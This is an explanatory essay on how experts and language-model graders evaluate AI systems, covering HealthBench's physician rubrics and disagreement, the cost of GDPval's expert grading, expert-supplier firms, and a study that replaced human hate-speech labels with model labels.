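HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and a patient, relative or health worker. Each ends with a message that the model under test must answer. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, a language model generated most of the conversations from physicians' lists, and OpenAI filtered them for relevance, realism and consistency. Others came from people trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

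For each conversation, physicians then wrote a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and whether the model followed instructions. The conversations fall into seven themes, including emergencies, global health, uncertainty (which OpenAI calls "hedging") and "context seeking", which tests whether a model asks for details it needs.

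### How points become a score

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A criterion with a negative value describes something a response should not do, so a response that does it loses points.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through an example in which a clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia and a large joint bleed. The patient's blood pressure is still falling after treatment with clotting factor. Dr. Info, a medical assistant made by the researchers' employer, recommended fluids and more clotting factor, but gave no dose and did not tell the clinician to call for help.

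| Criterion | Value | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to call for emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The score is the sum of the points divided by the most a response could earn:

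score = (−10 + 7) / (10 + 7 + 8) = −3 / 25 = −0.12

If the response had opened with one extra sentence telling the clinician to call the intensive care team, it would have scored 17 / 25 = 0.68, but with the same advice in the last paragraph, it would have scored 7 / 25 = 0.28. The doctor who wrote this rubric evidently thought that calling for help mattered more than everything else combined, and another doctor might have weighted it differently.

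Ravichandran and colleagues count negative scores as zero. HealthBench itself appears to keep them, judging by *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation. The choice affects the average. If one response scores −0.12 and another scores 0.60, the mean is 0.24 when the negative score is kept and 0.30 when it is counted as zero.

### A language model applies the criteria

Grading one model on the whole benchmark takes 48,562 yes-or-no decisions. If each decision took a minute, a doctor would need about 809 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work, and would have to repeat the work for each new model. OpenAI therefore uses its model GPT-4.1 as the grader, so the physicians only have to write the criteria once.

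Other researchers can reuse the criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied 41,180 of them to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, which the physicians had never seen.

To check the grader, OpenAI had 186 of the physicians judge responses against 34 "consensus criteria", which several physicians had validated in advance. They made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 response-criterion pairs, nearly all of which had two judges.

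Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time. OpenAI therefore reports macro F1, which gives equal weight to both answers. For each answer, F1 is:

F1 = 2 × (cases where both gave this answer) / (times the grader gave it + times the physician gave it)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The grader that always answers "met" gets 0.87 and 0, so its macro F1 is about 0.44.

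| Compared with individual physicians' labels | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reported by OpenAI | 0.709 |
| GPT-4.1, independent check on 3,000 cases | 0.707 |
| Gemma 4 31B, an open model | 0.698 |
| Other physicians | 0.672 |

The independent check comes from *Does the Citation Matter?*, and the last two figures come from *MeditronFO* (2026). The graders agreed with physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other, but a grader can do this without knowing more medicine. Suppose each doctor independently departs from the profession's usual view in 13% of cases. Two doctors will then disagree with each other in about 23% of cases, while a grader that always gives the usual view will disagree with each doctor in 13%.

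A stronger model is not necessarily a better grader. *MAM-AI* (2026) tested five graders against physicians' labels and found that GPT-5 marked criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did. GPT-5 may have been too strict or the physicians too generous, and we can't tell which from the physicians' labels. *MeditronFO* found that scores depend on the grader, so it does not compare its results with published ones.

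The check also covered only the consensus criteria. In the study of Google's AI Overviews, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation, such as the one about fluids for the haemophilia patient. GPT-4.1 may apply these more reliably because they often name a concrete fact, or less reliably because some require specialist knowledge.

### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed the 60,896 judgments and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. If every case had two judges, this would give a kappa of roughly:

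κ = (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

The chance agreement of 0.646 is high because both judges usually answer "met". Other medical evaluations have had similar difficulties. Two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the items they judged for *JHealthBench-L*, with a kappa of 0.51.

Disagreement varied somewhat by theme. It was highest for context seeking (30.0%) and emergency referrals (25.8%), and lowest for hedging (19.2%). The emergency figure is concerning because wrong answers can do the most harm there. Physicians' macro F1 against each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the themes.

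Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient doctors would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, overall disagreement fell by just 0.06 percentage points. They also found no sign that doctors agreed more within their own specialty, but they had to guess each doctor's specialty from the cases that doctor had judged.

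Missing information made the clearest difference to how often physicians disagreed. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked details or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where the medical evidence was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Apparently, doctors can agree that the evidence is unclear but fill in missing facts about a patient differently. Benchmark designers could add those facts, except in conversations meant to test whether a model asks for them. Most disagreement would still remain, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

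Some of the disagreement between physicians may come from individual doctors being inconsistent. No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Whatever the cause, disagreement limits how often any grader, including a new doctor who joins the panel, can match individual labels. Each case has two judges, and when they split, even an ideal grader can match only one of them. The best possible agreement is therefore 77.5% + 22.5% / 2, or about 89%.

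### When physicians wrote the answers

OpenAI also asked physicians to write responses, some from scratch and some by editing a model's answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that with models from September 2024, physicians who edited the answers improved them, while physicians who worked without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, unaided, outscored physicians on this test.

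OpenAI pointed out that doctors do not normally answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot. A rubric with 11 criteria also rewards thoroughness, and a busy doctor may leave out what seems obvious. Lower scores for doctors therefore do not show that they know less.

Scores kept rising after that. OpenAI published these percentages for three of its models, on the full benchmark and two subsets. "Hard" contains 1,000 difficult conversations, and "Consensus" uses only the 34 criteria that several physicians had validated:

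| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

The smaller GPT-5 mini scored 96.5 on Consensus, slightly above GPT-5. Doctors disagree on more than a fifth of such judgments, so a difference this small could depend on which doctors the grader agrees with. Scores did not rise steadily on Hard either, where Ravichandran and colleagues list later scores of 40 for GPT-5.1 and 42 for GPT-5.2.

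In 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, together with a free version of ChatGPT for clinicians. Its 525 conversations come from doctors who used a chatbot for consultations, documentation or research. About a third are attempts to expose a model's weaknesses, and OpenAI deliberately included more of the hardest ones. It also adjusts scores for length, because automated graders can favour long answers, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains. This time the physicians who wrote answers had unlimited time and access to the web, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*:

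| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

The doctors earned less than half of the available points on a test that other doctors had written, even though many of the conversations were included because models had trouble with them, which should have helped the doctors. Part of the shortfall probably reflects disagreement about what a good answer contains.

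By July 2026 the top score had risen to 60.5, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* leaderboard, which tracked only three models. The month before, OpenAI had said that its free default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, performed about as well as its frontier models on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*).

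Doctors did better in *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations that include images, where physicians who took time over their answers outscored the strongest model. MedRealMM differs from HealthBench in its patients, language and images, so it is hard to say which of these explains the result.

### Errors that the criteria miss

A rubric can only penalise the mistakes its author thought of. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how serious this problem is. They had o3 answer 500 HealthBench questions, then used another model to plant one error in each copy of an answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, checked 117 of the altered answers. In 80% of reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

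The original and the damaged answer most often got the same score. Farrow and colleagues measured how often the original scored higher, counting ties as half. Perfect detection would give 1 and guessing 0.5. HealthBench got 0.599, which means the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than the damaged version. The rubrics caught bad advice about urgency fairly well but often missed wrong doses, even though the reviewers agreed strongly that such errors matter.

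The haemophilia rubric suggests why. It gives eight points for stating a specific dose but doesn't include the correct one, so a response recommending a hundredfold overdose could earn all eight unless the grader caught the error without the rubric's help.

HealthBench Professional did even worse, close to guessing, probably because it has only about two criteria per question. This makes GPT-5.4's lead of only 4.4 points over the physicians harder to interpret, because dangerous errors on either side may not have lowered the score. The planted errors may not resemble the ones models make, but these results are a good reason not to treat a high score as evidence of safety.

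Farrow and colleagues also checked claims against evidence from the web. This caught roughly 78% of the planted errors in pairs that the rubric had scored equally. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong.

The way doctors phrase criteria also affects scores. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) examines criteria in HealthBench Professional that bundle several requirements. A response that meets one item in an "at least one of the following" list gets full marks. When Dixit and Hosseini split these lists into separate items, scores on the affected conversations fell by up to 15.9 points. The ranking of six models stayed the same, so bundling is a bigger problem for reading scores as absolute measures than for choosing between models. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that a doctor who wrote "at least one"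 may have intended one item to be enough.

Much of a rubric may also reflect only one doctor's opinion. OpenAI describes the Consensus subset as "validated by 2+ physicians", a label it does not give to the rest. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that the physicians who wrote HealthBench criteria did not have to explain their weights or link them to medical evidence. GAPS instead generates its criteria from clinical guidelines, which makes them easier to trace, but guidelines contain little about when to ask a frightened patient another question.

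### Whose medicine, and whose questions

The 262 doctors are far too few to cover all 1,560 combinations of 60 countries and 26 specialties. The conversations are less international than the panel: Liu and Liu (2025), in *Dissecting HealthBench*, found that 85% were in English, 3.8% in Spanish and 3.5% in Portuguese. The remaining 387 were spread over 29 languages, an average of 13 each. A model could give poor advice in most of these languages with little effect on its overall score.

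Good medical advice also depends on local drugs, guidelines and hospitals. Clinicians reviewed the adaptation of HealthBench for Japan, and Chinese physicians curated 30 criteria for each of the 2,500 cases in *ClinConsensus*. These projects are useful, but each needs more doctors, who are already scarce.

Liu and Liu think HealthBench captures the "patient's voice" better than exam questions do, because it covers worries such as pregnancy and dehydration. But a language model wrote most of the patients' messages, and doctors wrote the criteria. The doctors also decided whether an explanation would be clear to a layperson, and their checklists may leave out things that matter to patients, such as privacy. Liu and Liu suggest adding real transcripts and working with patient groups, partly because only 57 of the 674 diseases in the benchmark are rare.

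OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026), about the company's next benchmark, describes 80 or more licensed experts and discusses users' perspectives on mental health. According to Dixit and Hosseini, the benchmark has 1,215 conversations in eleven languages, and experts wrote the criteria. Nearly 40% of the criteria are penalties, whereas benchmarks like HealthBench Professional mostly reward what a response includes.

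### OpenAI as examiner and candidate

OpenAI paid for HealthBench, chose the physicians and supplied the grader, GPT-4.1, and its own models scored highest. This arrangement could cause problems even without bad faith. GPT-4.1 might give higher scores to answers written in the style of a related model, and a company naturally builds tests around the qualities it is already working on.

OpenAI replies that anyone can inspect the data and rerun the tests, and points out that its models also lead on outside evaluations, including Stanford's MedHELM. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that grading against criteria written by physicians was "a very good way to do such evaluations". Openness has helped outsiders confirm the grader's agreement with physicians and find the flaws described above. But the published checks compare the grader's labels with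 doctors' labels overall, which would not reveal a small preference for OpenAI's own answers.

Making the criteria public also has a drawback, because developers can train models to satisfy them. Farrow and colleagues cite research in which this kind of training made answers more complete but less factual.

SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an independent study that took a more direct approach. A team led by Rachel Draelos had 16 physicians read 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 questions like those patients ask. The physicians rated 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's as problematic. They considered 5% of Claude's answers and 13.5% of GPT-4o's unsafe.

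Those percentages are easier to understand than a score of 32 or 67 on HealthBench, and a doctor who reads the whole answer can notice an error that nobody expected. But doctors must repeat the review for every new model, and the models in this study were already old when it appeared in February 2026. OpenAI reports a much better figure for ChatGPT for Clinicians, with doctors rating 99.6% of responses safe and accurate in 6,924 conversations before launch. Different doctors judged different questions and a newer model, so the gap cannot be attributed to OpenAI's involvement alone.

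### Grading answers better than the grader's own

Even if models write better answers than doctors do, doctors may be able to set the standard, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. A doctor who forgets to mention fluids can still confirm that they belong in the answer. The reviewers in Farrow and colleagues' study also recognised that a planted dosing error was serious, even where the rubric had missed it.

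This advantage shrinks when an answer contains something the doctor doesn't know. A doctor may reject a correct recommendation based on a recent trial, much as the Google rater dismissed ginkgo. Automated graders have the same weakness. When Farrow and colleagues asked one to look for fabricated evidence, it often flagged real studies, especially those published after its training data ended.

Expert labels also become less informative as models improve. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad responses but disagree about borderline ones. Once models no longer fail in obvious ways, more of the differences between two strong models will be ones that doctors dispute. A developer could have several specialists discuss the disputed cases, but each label would take far more of their time.

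Another option is to measure what happens in clinics. Ravichandran and colleagues cite a study by OpenAI and the healthcare provider Penda Health that covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians who used an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Such a study tests whether a model helps doctors rather than how closely its writing resembles a doctor's, though someone still has to decide what counts as an error.

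## GDPval and the cost of expert grading

OpenAI's physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria once, and a language model can apply them to each new system. For GDPval, a test of professional work that OpenAI released later in 2025, experts also grade the answers, so every new result takes more of their time.

### Professionals compare finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. For each sector, it includes the jobs with the highest total wages among those done mainly on a computer. The full set has 1,320 tasks. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and the scores below come from this smaller set.

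Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a professional's finished work, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or legal document. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants as task writers. The writers needed at least four years of experience in the occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, background check, training course and quiz. Reviewers then checked each task about five times.

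Patwardhan and colleagues say a task takes a professional seven hours on average. A table in the same paper lists an average of 9.5 hours for the published tasks. A few very long tasks raise that average above the median of five hours.

To grade a model, other experts in the occupation read the request and the files, then rank two or more pieces of work without being told who or what produced them, and explain their choice. The first time an expert graded a given task, it took 109 minutes on average. The comparison is not perfectly blind, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok, xAI's chatbot, sometimes referred to itself by name.

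### How often the graders agreed

Two experts who graded the same work agreed 70.8% of the time. OpenAI trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. Both figures include agreement by chance, so the five-point gap may matter more than its size suggests.

Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts, so a grader who prefers the model and one who calls a tie agree by half. On this measure, two people who gave out verdicts at random in the same proportions would agree at least 50% of the time. Taking 50% as the chance level:

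two experts: (0.708 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.42

expert and automated grader: (0.657 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.31

The automated grader therefore reached at most three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance, and less if the true chance level is higher. It was also weakest on work by OpenAI's own strongest models, where the company most needed it. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, in some cases because they required internet access. OpenAI made the grader available to outsiders but does not consider it a full substitute for experts.

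The experts were not very consistent either. When a new group reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost to the human's, they judged the model's work better in 23% of their ratings. In about 3%, they called it catastrophic, a label for failures such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. A win rate counts such a failure the same as a loss over poor formatting.

### Scores and successors

In the 2025 paper the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, which matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, from April 2026, gives much higher figures:

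| Model | Won or tied against the professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

A score of 85% leaves little room to show further progress, but models can also be ranked against each other, as chess players are. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a launch announcement from July, uses GDPval-AA, a version of the test from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. On GDPval-AA, Claude Fable 5 scores 1,760 points and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 1,748. On the usual chess scale, a 12-point gap means graders would prefer the first model about 52% of the time. Such a rating can keep rising, but it doesn't measure whether either model's work is good enough for an employer to use.

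High scores on GDPval have not meant that models can replace staff. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The two strongest models were roughly level on Epoch's general index but 17 points apart on this test. Models probably do better on GDPval partly because its prompts contain everything they need to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

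OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) also tested whether GDPval predicts businesses' use of the strongest models, by comparing departments such as engineering and sales. Use tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). That would account for about 12% of the variation, and with only 19 departments the result is also compatible with no relationship.

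Newer benchmarks use harder tasks and often less human grading. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase to its main index. Industry experts built its tasks around projects that last several weeks and come with thousands of files. The firm keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. The same update added GDP.pdf, by the vendor Surge AI, and removed a well-known science test because models' scores were close to the maximum. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a language model grades GDP.pdf against a rubric, and an answer must meet every criterion to pass. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 30.7% of the time.

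In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) object to choosing occupations by their share of the economy. They expect most of AI's early revenue to come from a few fields where better models are worth a high price, such as chip design, finance and law, so they left out government, real estate and insurance. Their *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* reports that fourteen specialist suppliers helped make the 206 tasks. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark appeared in November. That makes GDPx more useful than GDPval for tracking the strongest models, but less useful for assessing AI on an estate agent's work.

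An expert can notice when a correct answer leaves out something important. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a client called Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024, asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, but it didn't mention that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past August 2027. A layperson would probably have passed the answer because everything in it was right.

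### What a judgment costs

The cost of a human evaluation is roughly:

cost = items × raters per item × hours per judgment × hourly rate + recruitment + checking + welfare support

The first two columns below are illustrative. The third estimates the cost of grading one model on GDPval, where the team collected three outputs for each of the 220 tasks and three experts graded each output.

| | Quick check (illustrative) | Expert review (illustrative) | GDPval, one model (estimate) |
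|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 660 |
| Raters per output | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Time per judgment | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 109 minutes |
| Total time | 50 hours | 500 hours | about 3,600 hours |
| Hourly rate | $15 | $100 | about $47 |
| Pay | $750 | $50,000 | about $170,000 |

The expert review costs 67 times as much as the quick check because each judgment takes ten times as long and the hourly rate is nearly seven times as high. A long task can therefore be expensive even at a modest wage.

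The GDPval figure could be too high or too low. The 109 minutes refer to an expert's first look at a task, and later comparisons probably go faster. An expert who ranks several models' work together also reads the files only once. But the $47 comes from median wages in each occupation, and Patwardhan and colleagues point out that people with 14 years of experience cost more. At $100 an hour, the same work would cost about $360,000.

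Recruiting experts can add substantially to the cost of grading. OpenAI had at least five experts in each of 44 occupations, or at least 220 people. If it accepted fewer than one applicant in ten, it must have had more than 2,200 applications. At half an hour of staff time each, reviewing them would take more than 1,100 hours before grading began.

Quality checks and rater welfare are smaller costs that evaluators can easily cut. In the illustrative expert review, regrading a tenth of the outputs to catch careless raters would cost another $5,000. If the outputs concerned self-harm, a paid 15-minute break after every two hours of reading would add $6,250. An evaluator who hires through a vendor also pays more than the wage, as OpenAI did with Sama.

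### Why fewer items is a poor saving

The most obvious way to save money is to grade fewer outputs. With 100 instead of 1,000, the $50,000 review costs $5,000. But the result becomes much less precise. If a model passes a share p of n independent items, the 95% margin of error is about:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With a pass rate of 50%, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points at 1,000 items and 9.8 at 100. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many items.

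The loss matters most when someone wants to compare two models. Suppose one gives a dangerous answer 10% of the time and another 5%. With 100 outputs from each, the margin of error on the difference is about seven points, so the evaluator could easily miss the difference or rank the models in the wrong order. With 1,000 each, the margin is 2.3 points and the difference is clear.

Published scores have the same problem. With 220 tasks, a score near 84% has a margin of error of up to about five points, which is larger than the 1.9-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. The comparison is somewhat more precise because both models did the same tasks, but not precise enough to be sure which model is better. Results for single occupations are far less reliable because each is based on only five tasks. Adding graders reduces the uncertainty about each piece of work, but not about whether five tasks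 represent the job.

Using fewer raters per output is sometimes a better way to save money than using a smaller sample. An evaluator could have one rater grade each of 900 outputs and three raters grade each of the other 100 to measure agreement. That takes 1,200 judgments instead of 3,000 and costs $20,000.

But this works badly when failures are rare. Suppose 2% of outputs are unsafe and each rater makes a mistake on 5% of items, independently of the others. Single raters would report a rate of 6.8%, more than three times the true rate, because most of the outputs they flagged would be false alarms. A majority vote of three raters would give 2.7%. Safety evaluations often look for rare failures, so they tend to need many items and several raters per item.

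Small budgets help explain why academic studies are so small. Mei and colleagues found that a typical sample had 170 outputs and three annotators. Grading it would cost $8,500 at the expert rate in the example, and its margin of error can be as wide as 7.5 points.

### Each new model repeats the bill

GDPval's human answers can be reused for years, but experts have to compare them with each new model's answers. OpenAI released three model families between April and September 2026, and GPT-5.6 came in three sizes. Grading all three sizes by the 2025 paper's method would cost about $510,000.

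A rubric that an automated grader can apply, like those of HealthBench and GDP.pdf, avoids much of this expense. But the saving lasts only while the test remains difficult, because experts have to write new tasks for each replacement test. Artificial Analysis brought forward changes to its index because models were improving quickly.

### The companies that supply experts

Developers get many of their experts from Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. Surge and Scale grew by selling labelled data, while Mercor began as a hiring service and moved into supplying doctors, lawyers, bankers and other professionals to AI companies by the hour. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in October 2025. The company said then that it was paying more than 30,000 experts an average of more than $85 an hour, and over $1.5 million a day in total.

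By the company's own figures, $1.5 million a day at $85 an hour buys about 17,600 hours of work, or about 35 minutes for each of the 30,000 people. Some probably work full-time and many not at all, so despite the hourly rate, Mercor's experts cannot count on a steady income, and neither can those on Scale's platform Outlier.

Reuters reported in 2025 that the data-labeling company Surge had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million at its competitor Scale. Most of this money probably paid for training data, so evaluators compete for experts with much bigger buyers, often the same companies whose models they want to test.

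Some suppliers now also publish benchmarks. Surge sells experts' work to developers, and its tax benchmark tests whether AI agents can do such work. Surge therefore has an interest in finding weaknesses that more of its data could fix. The example of Anna's flat is still convincing because anyone who knows the tax rule can check it, but the benchmark's overall score deserves more caution.

Experts have also had trouble over the personal data that suppliers hold about them. At the end of March 2026, Mercor confirmed a security breach linked to LiteLLM, a widely used open-source software package that attackers had compromised. Contractors then sued Mercor in the United States, alleging that it had failed to protect their personal data. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack.

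The breach also cost contractors income, though they had no part in the security failure. Wired reported that Meta paused its projects with Mercor, which left contractors on those projects unable to log hours. Experts can lose work when a client stops a project, even if their hourly rate is several times that of a Google rater.

The lawsuits also point to a drawback of careful screening. To verify that a rater is a lawyer or a nurse, a supplier may collect identity documents, employment histories and recorded interviews. Evaluators get more trustworthy labels, but the experts bear much of the risk of the records being stolen. Suppliers could reduce that risk by deleting documents after checking them, but this would make it harder to detect raters who later sell their accounts.

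### Who can pay

Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* argues that paying experts to write tasks, draft rubrics and grade results is too expensive for anyone without OpenAI's money. That is true at GDPval's scale, but smaller evaluations are possible, though an organisation's budget affects which questions it can answer.

A university team might be able to afford the $8,500 study, and perhaps the $50,000 one with a grant. It could hardly repeat either for every new model, so its results tend to describe systems that companies have already replaced. The team can instead use OpenAI's 220 published tasks and free automated grader, but then an evaluation meant to be independent relies on a grader made by one of the companies being tested. That grader also agrees less well with experts when it grades OpenAI's best models.

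Small firms are in a better position if they only want to know whether a model suits their own business. In Epoch's test, for example, the staff already knew the tasks and the standard, so Epoch didn't need to find outside graders and verify their degrees. The staff's time still costs money. The result may not apply to other employers, but a firm of ten accountants doesn't need a benchmark that covers 44 occupations.

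A public evaluator, such as a government safety institute, could pay once for a result that everybody can use. If ten universities each need the same $50,000 set of expert grades, sharing one set would save $450,000 in total. Publishing the tasks would let outsiders check them, but it would also let developers train on them. The evaluator could instead keep the tasks secret and let a few outside experts inspect them. It would still have to match what developers pay the same doctors and engineers.

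### Are these sums trivial beside computing budgets?

A large developer can easily afford expert grading. OpenAI spent about 700,000 GPU hours on automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's safeguards before launch. At an assumed price of $1.50 per GPU hour, that is just over $1 million, or about the cost of grading six models on GDPval. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices, so the $50,000 expert review costs about as much as 21 days of that use. A company that spends this much on computing can afford proper pay, paid breaks and counselling for the people who grade its models, so cost is unlikely to be the reason if it doesn't provide them.

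The comparison is very different for someone who tests models but doesn't train them. Based on Patwardhan and colleagues' figures, GPT-5 produced an average piece of work for about 76 cents, while one expert's review cost $86. All 660 outputs would cost about $500 to generate and $170,000 to grade. Nearly the whole bill is for human labour, so cheaper computing would hardly reduce it.

Higher pay also doesn't guarantee faster grading. Grading one model on GDPval takes about 3,600 hours, or about 82 hours for each of the 44 occupations, and the work has to go to people in the right occupation. With five experts per occupation, each would need about 16 hours, which is manageable over a few weeks alongside a full-time job. However, a developer that wants results before a launch may have only a few days. It can pay more people to work at once, but in a narrow specialty there may be only a handful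 who are qualified, available and willing.

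## Replacing human labels with model labels: a hate-speech experiment

A language model can label thousands of items in a few hours for a few dollars, without anyone having to read them. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) tested how well such labels replace human ones by training classifiers to detect anti-immigrant comments on TikTok, some with labels from crowdworkers and some with labels from language models. One stated aim was to reduce the need for people to read harmful content. The paper first appeared in April 2026, and by November the team had revised it, changing one of its main findings.

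### The comments and the labels

The team collected 467,660 comments on the videos of six German political parties. After it removed duplicates, emoji-only comments and comments in other languages, 277,902 remained. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, then picked out the 25,974 that discussed immigration.

Six people recruited through Prolific labelled 5,000 of these for £9 an hour. They were asked whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. The team had first asked ten other annotators only whether each comment was anti-immigrant, and their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.18). With two questions, the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.49 in a pilot and 0.44 in the main round, which is still modest.

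Three to six people labelled each of 1,200 comments, and their majority label became the standard for testing the classifiers. The other 3,800 comments, used for training, got one label each.

GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, an open model, labelled all 25,974 comments using the same two questions and guidelines. GPT-5.2 also labelled them using a single question. The team then compared seven ways of training a classifier. Three used human labels: all 3,800, up to 530 chosen at random, or up to 530 chosen by active learning, which picks the comments likely to improve the classifier most. Three used model labels for the same numbers of comments, and the last used model labels for about 25,000.

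The table gives macro F1, the measure OpenAI used to check HealthBench's grader, averaged over four classifiers.

| Training labels | Cost | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.732 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2, two questions | about $4 | 0.739 |
| 25,000 from GPT-5.2, two questions | $28 | 0.750 |
| 25,000 from GPT-5.2, one question | $43 | 0.745 |
| 25,000 from Qwen3.5, with reasoning | $73 | 0.735 |
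| 25,000 from Qwen3.5, without reasoning | $7 | 0.736 |

The sets of 530 labels cost $44 when people did the labeling and about 57 cents when GPT-5.2 did. These sets produced weaker classifiers, and active learning had no reliable advantage over random selection.

According to the paper's abstract, model labels at this scale outperform human ones, but only if the model answers the two questions. Both claims are a little strong. GPT-5.2's lead of 0.019 is small compared with the variation between classifiers and training runs, and one of the four classifiers did better with human labels. With 25,000 labels, the other three also did better with GPT-5.2's single-question labels than with human ones. The two questions made more difference with only 3,800 labels: the average was 0.739 with two questions and 0.706 with one.

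The estimated cost of the human training labels is probably too high, because the team divided its $416 bill by the number of comments, although each test comment needed at least three judgments and each training comment only one. Dividing by the number of judgments puts the training labels at about $194, which is seven times the $28 cost of GPT-5.2's labels, not eleven times. The remaining $222 paid for the test set, which the team needed whichever labels it used for training.

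### When policy criticism counts as hate

An earlier version of the paper relied on GPT-5.2's single-question labels, and there the errors differed sharply. One classifier trained on human labels wrongly flagged 124 comments and missed 87. The same classifier trained on GPT-5.2's labels wrongly flagged 243 and missed only 21. If the test set contained all 1,200 comments, about 260 of them anti-immigrant, the full results would be:

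| | Human labels | GPT-5.2 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-immigrant comments caught | 173 | 239 |
| Anti-immigrant comments missed | 87 | 21 |
| Other comments wrongly flagged | 124 | 243 |
| Other comments correctly passed | 816 | 697 |
| Macro F1 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

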